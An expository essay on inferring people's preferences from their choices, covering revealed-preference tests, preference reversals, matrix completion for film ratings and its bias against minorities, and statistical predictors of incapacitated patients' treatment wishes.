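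Passing the test can also mean very little. Someone who picked a basket at random on Ruth's new budget line would pass six times in seven. Crawford and Tian calculate what share of all possible behaviour passes as the number of goods grows, using prices as varied as those in Denver grocery data from the 1990s. With 10 shopping trips and 24 goods, 99.96% passes. Choices contradict each other only when spending is skewed towards particular goods in a specific pattern, which rarely happens when spending is spread randomly over many goods. With 50 trips, the pass rate rises more slowly as goods are added, but it still reaches 95% by 20 goods.

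One remedy is to assume that people have separate tastes for different groups of goods, so that, for instance, the price of soap doesn't affect how they rank fruits. Dividing the 24 goods into six such groups cuts the share that passes to 7% at most. This makes the test demanding again, but only because the economist has assumed more about the shopper.

Forecasters sometimes build the axiom into their software. *GARP-EFM* (2026) describes an attempt to improve a foundation model, a large general-purpose prediction system, with artificial purchase histories that satisfy GARP. The test used real people from an experiment. The model received the first 35 of each person's 50 choices and had to predict the last 15. Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP across all 50. A model can predict people well using an assumption that is false of most of them, so accurate predictions would not be evidence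 that those people have a stable ranking.

Shoppers may avoid some contradictions in their choices but not others. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) show that if people obey Samuelson's weak axiom without maximising utility, Varian's method may reveal too little about what they prefer. The paper offers different bounds for such shoppers.

### Consistent and misread

Ruth's purchases might be consistent and still mislead us about her preferences. She may hate apples and buy them for her son. Perhaps four people share her loyalty card, and the purchases reflect a compromise among them. Or she may put three quarters of her fruit money into apples out of habit, without comparing anything. That habit would pass any GARP test, because it matches one of the utility functions that fit her purchases. Chen and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people who look like utility maximisers often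 follow such rules of thumb.

Preferences are harder to infer for people with few recorded purchases. Chen and colleagues could run their analysis only on customers who had bought both meat and vegetables every month for two years. For someone who shops at the market, or visits the store only twice a year, the bounds on their preferences are so wide that nearly any guess fits. A forecaster who insists on a number will rely most heavily on assumptions for these people.

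The economist Amartya Sen made a deeper objection in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), that people's choices may not reveal their preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose they have grown up with a rule against informing, and both stay silent. An observer who infers their preferences from their choices will conclude that each cares about the other's sentence. But each may care only about their own, and be following the rule because that's what decent people do. Sen added that economists had tested the axioms on very few choices, and believed them mainly because they sounded right as a description of someone with preferences. If so, economists were relying on the idea of preference to justify a theory that was meant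 to do without it.

Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) separates sympathy, where another person's suffering makes you feel worse, from commitment, where you act on a principle even though it leaves you worse off. In Sen's example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large one. The second boy asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, of course, and the second replies, "Then what are you complaining about?" That reply works only if sympathy would have made the first boy enjoy the small apple more. If he would have taken it out of politeness, his choice would not have shown which apple he'd have enjoyed more.

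A forecast can still be accurate, because a boy who takes the small apple out of politeness is as predictable as one who likes small apples, at least while somebody is watching. The difference in motive matters more when an official treats the forecast as a measure of what would be good for the boy. Calling every choice a preference makes it impossible to ask whether someone ever chooses against their own interests.

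### What the shopper believes

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks the inference fails even earlier. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024), he calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable" and argues that preferences are rankings in a person's mind that take into account everything the person considers relevant. These rankings produce choices only when combined with beliefs, which is why Sam's spoonful of wasabi was misleading. If Ruth buys pears because she wrongly thinks the apples have sold out, her receipt doesn't show that she prefers pears to apples.

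Hausman thinks it doesn't help much to say that Ruth prefers apples because she *would* choose them. A statement about what she would choose is a prediction, not an actual choice. Making that prediction requires attributing to her a present disposition to take the apples if she believed she could have either, and Hausman considers that disposition a preference in the mind after all.

The most sustained recent defence is the philosopher Johanna Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). Thoma accepts that beliefs matter but includes them in the description of the options. On this account, Ruth chose pears when, as far as she knew, there were only pears, so she did not choose them over apples. If economists describe her options as she sees them, they can still treat a preference as a pattern in choices, without any theory of what motivates her.

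Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, adds a positive argument. A woman drinks coffee most mornings for the taste, but has tea before an important meeting to keep calm. To fit her into a consistent ranking, the economist must distinguish coffee on an ordinary morning from coffee before an important meeting, and do the same for everything else that could affect her choice. It is implausible that she has opinions about all these finely described options. It is more plausible that her choices follow a pattern, which may come from deliberation on one day and habit on the next. The theory can leave open which, so it can cover pigeons as well as people.

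Beck replies that someone has to decide which details go into the description. Thoma's rule is to include a feature if the woman would choose differently when she believed it was present. But the obvious reason why a meeting makes a difference and the colour of the mug doesn't is that she cares about the meeting and not about the colour. On Beck's account, the rule therefore brings back the motives Thoma left out. Thoma's defenders could answer that, by watching enough mornings, one can often discover that a feature changes her choices without knowing why. That is fair, but it doesn't help with mornings unlike any so far, which are the ones a forecaster has to predict.

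The dispute changes less for a shop than it seems to, because neither side thinks a receipt showing what Ruth bought and what she paid is enough by itself. Both also want to know her beliefs, Hausman to find her preference and Thoma to describe her options.

### Two questions, two rankings

All of this assumes that Ruth's ranking stays the same however she expresses it. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested that assumption in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. One bet in each pair had a high chance of a small win, and the other had a low chance of a bigger one. In the first experiment, 173 students chose a bet from each pair. Later they saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

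Somebody who prefers the safe bet should ask a higher price for it. But 127 of the 173 students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite mistake, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was much rarer, and 144 students never made it, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

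The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this work as far as economics was concerned. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) lists 13 possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion and the experimenters being psychologists. In one pair of bets, the safe bet gave 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1, and the long shot gave 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Grether and Plott paid 44 students a flat fee and let another 46 play for real money, under a selling procedure that made it best to name an honest price. Among the flat-fee students, 56% of choices of the safe bet came with a higher price for the long shot, compared with 70% among those playing for real money. The opposite reversal happened in at most 13% of cases. Grether and Plott reported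 that their explanations had failed.

Many psychologists concluded that people construct preferences when asked for them, and that the question partly shapes those preferences. When asked for a price, people start from the $16 and adjust too little. When asked to choose, they give more weight to the near-certain win. On this account, they had no existing ranking of the two bets for either method to uncover.

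The reversals alone show only that at least one of the two answers doesn't reflect a fixed ranking. People may still have one that the pricing question distorts. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the possible causes and traced about two thirds of reversals to people overpricing the long shot. Only about a tenth came from preferences that were actually circular.

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) had business students write down the last two digits of their social security number, say whether they would pay that many dollars for various goods, and then bid for them. Students with the highest numbers bid an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those with the lowest about $16. The arbitrary number had helped set the level of their bids, yet they still valued related goods in a sensible order, for instance bidding more for the keyboard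 than for a trackball. Such people could pass a GARP test, which checks only for contradictions between choices.

### When choices disagree

B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel looked for a way to judge people's welfare without first settling what their true preferences are. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) separates the options from the circumstances of the choice, such as which option is the default or the wording of the question. Bernheim and Rangel rank option *x* above option *y*, written *x* P\* *y*, if and only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, under any of the circumstances that count.

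The rule removes the circle in the bets example. Suppose someone takes the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $3.80. If her prices predict her choices, she would take the long shot over $5 in cash, and the $5 over the safe bet. Now suppose she chooses from all three. If she picks the safe bet, she has picked it when the $5 was available, so the rule no longer ranks the $5 above it. Whichever option she picks, the rule drops the comparison that ranked another option above it.

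Because the rule is so cautious, it often gives no ranking. If Ruth buys whichever fruit the shop puts at eye level, the rule does not rank apples against pears for her. Nor does it rank donating against not donating for a person who would remain an organ donor under an opt-out law and a non-donor under an opt-in one, and these are the people whose wishes a government wants to presume. The more ways of asking economists try, the fewer options they are likely to be able to rank.

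Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard choices made under a clear misunderstanding. For example, an American in London who looks left before stepping into the road does not reveal a wish to be run over. But deciding which choices are mistakes requires evidence about attention and belief, which Samuelson had hoped to do without, and it gives a good deal of power to whoever decides. An economist who discarded all the students' pricing answers would conclude that they preferred the safe bet, while one who discarded all their choices would conclude that they preferred the other bet.

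An undecided comparison can also reflect either indifference or an inability to compare the options. Gerasimou (2021) ran an experiment to distinguish the two, and suggests that models which allow for both can describe people's choices more accurately and help recover preferences that are stable but weak or incomplete. If Ruth is indifferent, nobody wrongs her by picking either fruit.

Some decisions can be made without knowing what a shopper would prefer. Suppose a tax caused the rise in the price of apples from £1 to £2, and the government wants to compensate Ruth, who had £4 to spend. If she would have been just as happy with pears, she needs nothing. If she insists on three kilos of apples for every kilo of pears, she needs £3. The government can't tell from her first purchase where she falls between those figures, but £3 will always be enough, because she can then buy her old basket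 or spend the money on something she likes better.

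## Film ratings: filling in a table of tastes

Ruth's receipts left a wide range of possible forecasts because the economist used only her data. A film service can give a narrower answer by also using other people's data. It has a subscriber's ratings of some films and millions of other people's ratings of thousands of films, and it uses the patterns among them to impute a rating for every film the subscriber has never rated. This method is called matrix completion, and researchers have since applied it to votes in public consultations and to the preferences of chatbot users. Film ratings are a good example of how it works because one company published its table of ratings and thousands of people tried to fill in the missing ones.

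### The Netflix Prize

On 2 October 2006 Netflix, then a film rental company, released a preference table and offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' ratings with an error 10% lower than its own system's. According to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012), the table had a row for each of 480,189 anonymous customers and a column for each of 17,770 films. Of its roughly 8.5 billion cells, about 100 million contained a rating from one to five stars, and the other 98.8% were empty.

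Netflix held out another 2.8 million ratings, told the contestants which customer and film each one belonged to, and asked them to predict the stars. It published every team's score on half of these ratings and used the other half to pick the winner, so that nobody could tune a program to the answers. The score was the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

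| What the prediction uses | Error in stars |
|---|---|
| One average for all films and customers | 1.1296 |
| Each film's average | 1.0528 |
| Each film's average and each customer's generosity | 0.9841 |
| Netflix's own system | 0.9525 |
| Hidden factors | 0.9167 |
| Prize target | 0.8572 |
| Winning entry, July 2009 | 0.8567 |

The figures for Netflix's system, the target and the winner come from the secret half of the hidden ratings, and the other figures come from a similar set in the same pool. A second team matched the winner to four decimal places but submitted 20 minutes later. Feuerverger and colleagues think a 10% improvement was close to the best possible with this data, partly because people don't rate consistently.

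Knowing which films are popular and which customers rate generously reduced the error from 1.13 to 0.98, about half of the total improvement. Neither fact is about a particular customer's tastes. Contestants mostly competed on the other half of the improvement.

This test, like any that uses held-out ratings people chose to give, shows little about the empty cells. The filled cells were also spread very unevenly. Almost half the customers had rated *Miss Congeniality*, while one film had three ratings. Five customers had rated more than 10,000 films each, and many had rated fewer than five. But Netflix spread the hidden ratings more evenly among customers, so those with few ratings had more weight in the test than in the training data.

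### How a program fills the cells

Three members of the winning team explain the main method in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009). Their example is a customer called Joe and the film *Titanic*. The average rating of all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 stars above average, and Joe is a harsh critic who gives 0.3 stars less than most people. A first guess at Joe's rating of *Titanic* is therefore 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

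The program then adjusts for Joe's tastes. It scores each film on a few dozen hidden factors, and scores each person on how much they like films that are high on each factor. It multiplies the two scores for each factor and adds up the results to get the adjustment. Suppose there are two factors, and *Titanic* scores 1 and 0.5 on them while Joe scores −0.8 and 0.6. The adjustment is −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5, and the imputed rating falls to 3.4.

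The program finds the factors itself. Koren and colleagues looked at the first two it found in the Netflix table. The first ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films for a young male audience to serious films with strong female leads, and the second from quirky independent films to formulaic blockbusters. Some factors have no obvious meaning, and then nobody can tell Joe in words why the program predicts he would dislike a film.

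To find the scores, the program looks for the ones that make this total as small as possible:

Σ (*r* − *r̂*)² + λ(Σ‖*p*‖² + Σ‖*q*‖²)

The first sum covers only the known ratings, where *r* is the real rating and *r̂* is the prediction. The second part penalises large scores, which statisticians call regularisation. In it, *p* is a person's list of scores, *q* is a film's, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. The full version also penalises the adjustments for popular films and generous customers. Without a penalty, the program could fit the few known ratings almost perfectly by giving people extreme scores, and then predict badly everywhere else.

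Finding both sets of scores at once is hard, but finding either is easy when the other is fixed. One common method, alternating least squares, therefore works in turns:

1. Give every person and film small random scores.
2. Hold the people's scores fixed and find the film scores that make the total smallest.
3. Hold the film scores fixed and do the same for the people.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores stop changing, which usually takes a few dozen rounds.

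The total never rises from one round to the next, but it can settle at different values depending on the random start. Feuerverger and colleagues found that the differences were small and that averaging several runs could improve the predictions. Still, a customer's imputed rating can depend slightly on random numbers unrelated to the customer.

The penalty shrinks customers' scores more when they have rated few films. Suppose the only hidden factor is a liking for horror, λ is 1, and a new customer has rated one horror film, which scores 1 on the factor. She gave it two stars more than the averages would suggest. The penalty lowers her best-fitting score from 2 to 2 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1. If she had rated ten such films this way, her score would be 20 ÷ (10 + 1), or about 1.8. One rating is weak evidence, so shrinking her score is reasonable, but it makes newcomers with unusual tastes look more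 ordinary than they are.

Some rows contain more than one person's ratings. Koren and colleagues mention that the person giving the ratings can change within a household. A program that fits such a row well may have inferred tastes that nobody in the household has.

### When the guesses are certain to be right

Candès and Recht (2008) proved in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* that a program can, under some conditions, fill in a table without error. The paper begins with the example of a survey that people have only partly filled in. The first condition is that the table is low-rank, meaning that a small number of hidden factors are enough to reconstruct all of it, so it contains far less information than its size suggests. With 40 factors, a table the size of Netflix's would depend on about 20 million independent numbers, so 100 million ratings might be enough to reconstruct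 it.

The second condition is that the factors are spread over many people and many films. Candès and Recht give the example of a table with a 1 in one corner and 0 everywhere else. It has only one factor, but someone who sees a random 90% of the cells has a 10% chance of missing the 1, and would then have no reason to suspect that it exists. A similar problem can arise with a film that one person adores and everyone else ignores.

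Third, the known cells must be a random sample of the whole table. If a row has no known cells, no method can recover it.

When all three conditions hold, a program can look at every table that agrees with the known cells and choose the one with the smallest total of singular values. A singular value measures how much of the table one factor accounts for. For a table with *n* rows and *n* columns and a small number of factors *r*, this gives exactly the right answer, with very high probability, if the number of known cells is at least

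*C* · *n*^1.2 · *r* · log *n*

where *C* is a fixed constant. *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (2009) brought the requirement down to roughly *n* times *r*, multiplied by a power of log *n*, and showed that no method could manage with much less.

Film ratings don't meet these conditions. Candès and Recht say only that people commonly believe a few factors explain taste, so the table "may be approximately low-rank". Even if tastes were that simple, the ratings might not be. Gunasekar, Koyejo and Ghosh (2016), in *Preference Completion from Partial Rankings*, point out that converting a feeling to a whole number of stars can add many factors to the table. The filled cells also aren't a random selection, since one film has three ratings and another has more than 200,000.

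The proof therefore doesn't explain why the method worked for Netflix. Coregliano and Malliaris (2025) write in *Sample completion, structured correlation, and Netflix problems* that nearly twenty years later there was still essentially no theoretical explanation. They offer one with a weaker requirement, which lets the program get a small fraction of the cells wrong as long as a large enough table can make that fraction as small as desired.

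One of their own examples shows how little that can help a viewer. Suppose everybody likes exactly one film. If a person's favourite isn't among the known cells, the program can guess that the person likes nothing, which is wrong in only one cell of the row. With 1,000 films, at least 99.9% of the cells are right, but the program has nothing to recommend to anyone whose favourite wasn't already known.

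### How a minority's tastes disappear

The same thing can happen to one group and not another. Suppose eight people have said whether they like each of four films, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of six people | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of two people | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two blocks of likes each need their own factor. A block's singular value is the square root of its number of cells, which is √12, or about 3.46, for the larger block and √4 = 2 for the smaller. The best one-factor fit keeps the factor with the largest singular value, so it reproduces the larger block perfectly and fills the rest of the table with zeros. It therefore predicts that the other two people like nothing, yet it gets 28 of the 32 cells (87.5%) right.

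This is majority amplification, because the six people account for 75% of the real likes but 100% of the imputed ones. If the service has to recommend something to the other two, it will probably suggest A or B because they are the most popular.

A second factor would fix this table, and real systems use dozens. But real tables contain far more than two groups, and the designer has to stop adding factors somewhere. The penalty can do similar damage however many factors there are. If we leave out the adjustments for averages, the best fit to this table lowers each singular value by λ. When λ is 1, the program predicts 0.71 for the majority's likes and 0.5 for the minority's, though both should be 1. When λ is 2, it predicts 0.42 for the majority's likes and 0 for the minority's.

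A one-factor fit keeps the group that contributes more to the table, even if that group has fewer people. If the two people had liked seven films instead of two, their singular value would be √14, or 3.74, and the fit would keep them and drop the other six people. On a film site, the group that contributes most could be a small number of people who rate everything.

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) turns this into a general theorem. The theorem assumes that people and items each divide into two groups, and that nobody likes any of the other group's items. It also assumes that even the weakest factor in the majority's block has a larger singular value than the strongest in the minority's. The service keeps only factors with singular values above a cut-off, which represents the limit on how much it can learn about people, and this cut-off falls in the gap between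 the two blocks. In the eight-person table, that gap runs from 2 to 3.46. Under these assumptions, everyone in the majority gets their favourite item, while everyone in the minority gets a popular item they don't like.

That version starts from a complete table. When cells are missing, a minority can vanish because the service happens not to see any of its likes. If the service has a 10% chance of seeing each cell of the eight-person table, it will miss all four of the minority's likes about 66% of the time, and all twelve of the majority's about 28% of the time. If every known rating of C and D is a zero, the simplest way to complete those columns is with more zeros. Fedorova and colleagues admit that other completions may fit the known cells equally well, so a program might not choose this one.

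They make strict assumptions, and tastes in films overlap far more than those assumptions allow. They also prove similar results for groups that share some tastes. The theorem shows that a method can fail a minority while working exactly as intended, but not how often this happens.

### What happened with real books and films

Fedorova and colleagues also ran a test with data from Goodreads, a site where readers keep lists, or shelves, of books that interest them. They used a small language model instead of matrix completion, and trained it on 85,238 readers' histories with young-adult books. They then gave it four books from 2015 and had it pick the two that a reader had put on their shelf. For 21,310 other readers, at least one of its two picks was right 98.8% of the time.

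That result is less impressive than it sounds, because picking two of the four at random would get at least one right five times in six. The model also did badly on less popular authors. When the two wrong options came from the 100 most popular authors, it recommended Edwidge Danticat's book to only 1 of the 15 readers who had shelved it, and Allan Stratton's to 2 of 21. Random picking would have included each book half the time. The researchers chose ten authors whom the model rarely recommended correctly, and each had only 10 to 26 interested readers in the test, so these figures show how bad the problem can get but not how common it is. They also don't show that dropped factors were the cause, because the model didn't use hidden factors to fill in a table.

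The researchers then imitated a campaign in which fans of popular books promote neglected authors. They altered the records of 80% of the readers whose correct recommendations included one of the 30 most popular books, adding one of the neglected books and some of the authors' earlier work. The retrained models recommended the ten authors to at least 90% of interested readers, and overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%. These readers got better recommendations because thousands of other people's records were now false. In a survey of 100 users of real platforms, 32 said they had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. A service that treats every click as a sign of the user's own taste will misjudge what these people like.

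Other evidence suggests that hidden-factor methods don't always favour the majority. *Crank up the volume* (Lin, Mobasher and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods on film ratings from 981 men and 278 women. About 72% of the men's choices were action films and the rest were romances, while the women's choices were split evenly. Two neighbourhood methods, which rely on similar people or similar films, raised the share of action films for both sexes. This gave the women's recommendations a bias that their own ratings didn't have, probably because most of the available neighbours were men. But two hidden-factor methods, BiasedMF and SVD++, moved the men's recommendations towards an even split and left fewer unwanted action films in the women's. A third hidden-factor method had mixed effects.

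The even split that BiasedMF and SVD++ recommended happened to suit the women, but this doesn't show that the methods predicted women's tastes better. The split might have come from a method that was bad at telling anyone's tastes apart. On a measure of how well each method ranked films, where 1 is perfect, BiasedMF scored 0.20 and SVD++ scored 0.17, while showing everyone the most popular films scored 0.48. The two methods also recommended romances to ten men who had chosen none.

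The low scores fit a point Gunasekar and colleagues make about the squared-error objective. People use predicted ratings to rank films, and a method with a low squared error often ranks them poorly. A program can be off by half a star on every film and still rank them perfectly, or be very close on most films and get the top of the list wrong. The alternative Gunasekar and colleagues propose ignores the size of the ratings and tries to match only the order in which each person ranked the films.

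Lin and colleagues also mention a 2018 study of book ratings by Michael Ekstrand and others, in which factorisation strengthened readers' leanings towards male or female authors even more than neighbourhood methods did. Factorisation can therefore amplify or dampen the majority's tastes, depending on the version and the data, so a service would have to test its own system.

### Ratings that nobody gives

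Such a test needs ratings from the cells that people leave empty. The Yahoo radio study got them by asking listeners to rate random songs, which received far fewer high marks than the songs they had chosen to rate. This is slightly puzzling, because about 78% of the listeners said in a survey that they "very often" rated songs they hated, a larger share than said so about songs they merely liked. Listeners that ready to mark songs down should have given plenty of low ratings to the songs they chose.

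A likely explanation is that a rating appears only if someone hears a song and then decides to rate it. Marlin and colleagues note that listeners could steer the station towards music they liked, so they would have heard fewer songs they hated. Ratings were therefore missing not at random, partly because of what listeners did and partly because of what the service played them. A service that looks only at how people respond to its suggestions will miss the effect of its own choices about what to play.

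According to *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018), the published data contain about 300,000 ratings that 15,400 listeners chose to give to 1,000 songs, so about 98% of the table's cells are empty. Marlin and colleagues trained models on ratings that listeners chose to give and tested them on ratings of randomly selected songs. A model with even a simple account of how the chance of rating a song depends on how much the listener likes it did significantly better than one that treated the empty cells as missing at random.

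Random exposure can find errors that an ordinary held-out test can't, but this version also had gaps. The 1,000 songs each had at least 500 ratings already, so the test left out obscure music, where guesses are likely to be worst. The listeners had all volunteered by clicking on a link, and had already rated at least ten of the songs. Ten ratings per person are enough to estimate the average error, but not to show which listeners' ratings the model predicts badly. To find out whether it fails fans of a small genre, an analyst has to suspect the problem first and then check those listeners separately.

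Random ratings are hard to collect, since people have to be played songs they probably won't like. Propensity weighting tries to correct the ratings a service already has. It weights each known rating by the inverse of its propensity, which is the probability that the rating appears in the table. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) gives the example of horror films, whose ratings come mostly from horror fans. Suppose 50 fans would give a film five stars and 50 other people would give it one, so the true average is 3. Each fan rates it with a probability of 0.8, and each of the others with a probability of 0.1. The service will see about 40 five-star ratings and 5 one-star ratings, an average of 4.6. If it counts each five-star rating as 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 ratings and each one-star rating as 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, it gets 50 of each, and the average is 3 again.

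The same weights can correct a measured error. If *e* is the error in a known cell and ρ is the cell's propensity, the estimated average error over the whole table is

(1 / number of cells) × Σ *e* / ρ

with the sum taken over the known cells. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) uses the idea for both training and testing. It keeps the model of who rates what separate from the model of what they like, so a designer can add the weights to many existing systems.

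The correction works only if the propensities are right. If the service wrongly estimates that the other people rate horror films with a probability of 0.2, it will count 50 fives and 25 ones and get an average of 3.7. It can't learn the true figure from the ratings alone. A small sample of random ratings can help, and some researchers use one.

Very small propensities can make the estimated average unstable even when they are correct. If the other people rated the film with a probability of 0.01, the service would usually see none of their ratings, and the average would stay at 5. When one of them did rate it, that rating would count 100 times. *A Survey on Causal Inference* lists several later methods that try to reduce these swings, but *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) still lists serious weaknesses in the approach. If the propensity is zero because the service never shows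 the film to certain people, it has no ratings from them to weight.

### When a suggestion becomes a decision

Film services guess that someone will enjoy a western without asking permission, and hardly anyone thinks they should ask. A bad suggestion wastes a few seconds, or an evening at worst. The viewer can see that it is wrong and choose something else, so in Enoch's terms they keep their sovereignty, however poor the guess. An organ donor who left no instructions cannot correct a wrong guess about what they wanted.

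It also matters what else the service does with the ratings, though, because someone who rates films to get better suggestions has agreed to very little beyond that. Researchers Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could identify some of Netflix's anonymous customers by matching the published table to public reviews on another site. Four customers sued, and in 2010 Netflix settled the case and dropped its plans for a second contest.

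The case for not asking permission also depends on viewers being able to find the films that aren't recommended. Nobody reads through 17,770 titles, so guesses about viewers' tastes determine much of what they watch if they fill the first screen, and nearly all of it if they also order the search results. Viewers who can turn down a recommendation still can't object when a film they have never heard of is left out. The people who made that film also lose their audience, though they had no part in the arrangement.

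The service may not notice either. In one version of Fedorova and colleagues' model, the service judges itself by total engagement, which doesn't depend on whether it recommends the right things. A service could keep its guesses as suggestions by leaving them out of search and browsing and letting people switch them off. It could also reserve a few places on the screen for films chosen at random. Every film would then have some chance of being seen, and the service would know exactly what that chance was, which is required for propensity weighting.

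Otherwise the errors can go unnoticed. Suppose the service with eight viewers acts on its one-factor fit and shows everyone only A and B. In its next table, which covers only those two films, six people like both and two like neither. One factor fits that table perfectly, so the service's measured accuracy rises from 87.5% to 100%, even though two viewers are now shown nothing they like.

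## Incapacitated patients: predicting the treatment they would choose

A patient in a coma can't turn down a treatment the way a viewer can ignore a bad film recommendation. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stops at home. An ambulance crew revives her, but lack of oxygen has severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, kept alive by artificial nutrition and hydration. Her doctors ask the family whether to continue. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

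*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to decide when a key decision came up. It also sets out the usual order of standards for deciding on a patient's behalf. If the patient stated a preference in advance, whoever decides for her should follow it. If she didn't, they should use substituted judgment, which means deciding as she would have decided, based on her values, past choices and remarks. If nobody knows anything about her values, or she never had capacity, they should choose what would benefit her most. Substituted judgment therefore depends on an inferred preference, which relatives usually have to supply.

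### How well relatives guess

Researchers test relatives by describing hypothetical illnesses to a competent person, asking which treatments that person would want, and asking a relative to predict the answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed such studies in 2006 and found that relatives were wrong about a third of the time.

Earp and colleagues write that relatives' accuracy "seems to hover around chance", which is too harsh as a general statement. These relatives were right about two thirds of the time, while guessing between two options would be right half the time. The same paper makes a more defensible, narrower claim that relatives do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, which is also when doctors most need to know what the patient wanted.

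A better benchmark than a coin flip is a rule that predicts the most common answer for every patient. Smucker, Houts and colleagues found in 2000 that this rule predicted elderly patients' choices about life-sustaining treatment as well as did the relatives or friends the patients had picked to decide for them. In a 2002 study by Houts and colleagues, the rule did as well as they did or better.

Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) found in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* that 65.2% of older adults in Switzerland wanted resuscitation if their heart stopped. Anyone who predicted "yes" for all of them would be right 65% of the time but wrong about every person who would refuse. This is majority amplification, as with presumed consent. A group of relatives could be right equally often, with their mistakes spread across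 patients who would accept resuscitation and patients who would refuse it. A husband who has heard his wife talk about her unusual wishes might predict them correctly, which the rule can never do.

### Learning from other patients

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version of the rule, the patient preference predictor. They would survey many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then predict an incapacitated patient's wishes from the answers of similar people.

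Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, gives an example. The patient is a 34-year-old unmarried man with a college degree. Among such men, 90% prefer the first of two treatments, 8% prefer the second and 2% don't mind. The model predicts that he prefers the first, with 90% confidence. If doctors follow it for 100 such men, they will treat eight of them against their wishes. More detail about each patient would make the groups smaller and their members more alike, but the model would still be wrong about anyone whose preference differed from that of most of his group.

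Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues built the first working predictor, which they describe in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and ageing, who had said whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. After comparing several machine-learning techniques, they trained three models. One used only demographic facts, another used information a hospital would probably have on file, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. They tested the models by fivefold cross-validation, which splits the participants into five groups and predicts each group's answers using a model trained on the other four.

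The best mean accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. All three models, including the one given only demographic facts, predicted the answers better than partners of people in the same sample did. This comparison is fairer than one with relatives in older studies, who were asked different questions about different illnesses.

The best model improves only slightly on the simplest rule, which is to predict that everyone wants resuscitation. If about 65% of this sample wanted it, as in Meier and colleagues' survey, that rule would have come within five or six points of the best model. The comparison is rough because the two samples aren't identical.

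An overall accuracy of 70.6% is also a poor guide to how well a model predicts what patients in the minority want. If 652 of 1,000 people want resuscitation and 348 don't, a model that is right about 706 of them could identify everyone who wants it but only 54 (16%) of those who don't. It could also be right about 71% of each group. The first model would be of little use to doctors who resuscitate by default, because it would predict that nearly everyone wants resuscitation.

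The answers that the model learns from can be based on mistakes. Meier and colleagues found that people who overestimated the survival rate after resuscitation were more likely to want it. A predictor trained on such answers will reproduce the wishes of people who misunderstood the treatment.

Someone who correctly predicts a patient's choice about one treatment can still be wrong about another. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* (2023) found that most Swiss people aged 58 and over wanted resuscitation, but that most would also forgo life-prolonging treatment if at high risk of permanent mental incapacity. S might have wanted the ambulance crew to restart her heart but not wanted the feeding tube six months later.

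Rid and Wendler considered three roles for a predictor. Doctors and relatives could simply discuss its prediction, follow it unless a relative objected (a weak default), or follow it unless they had a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values (a strong default). Hubbard and Greenblum go further and argue that a predictor should replace relatives if it is more accurate and less biased. At 70% accuracy, even a strong default would be hard to justify. It would put the burden of proof on the relatives of patients with unusual wishes, and such patients without relatives would have nobody to speak up for them.

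### Statistics and the single case

Better data might one day produce a much more accurate predictor. Sharadin asks whether it would then be acceptable to act on its predictions, and compares the problem with a puzzle from law. A blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company operates 99% of the blue buses in her city, and the Red Bus Company operates the other 1%. A somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to Red Bus. If the witness is right 80% of the time, the odds are still about 25 to 1 that it belonged to Blue Bus, and in a civil case Jane only has to show that this is more likely than not. Yet most American courts would not find against Blue Bus on this evidence, even if its share were 99.9%. Lawyers call this naked statistical evidence, and courts generally want evidence about the particular bus, such as a second witness.

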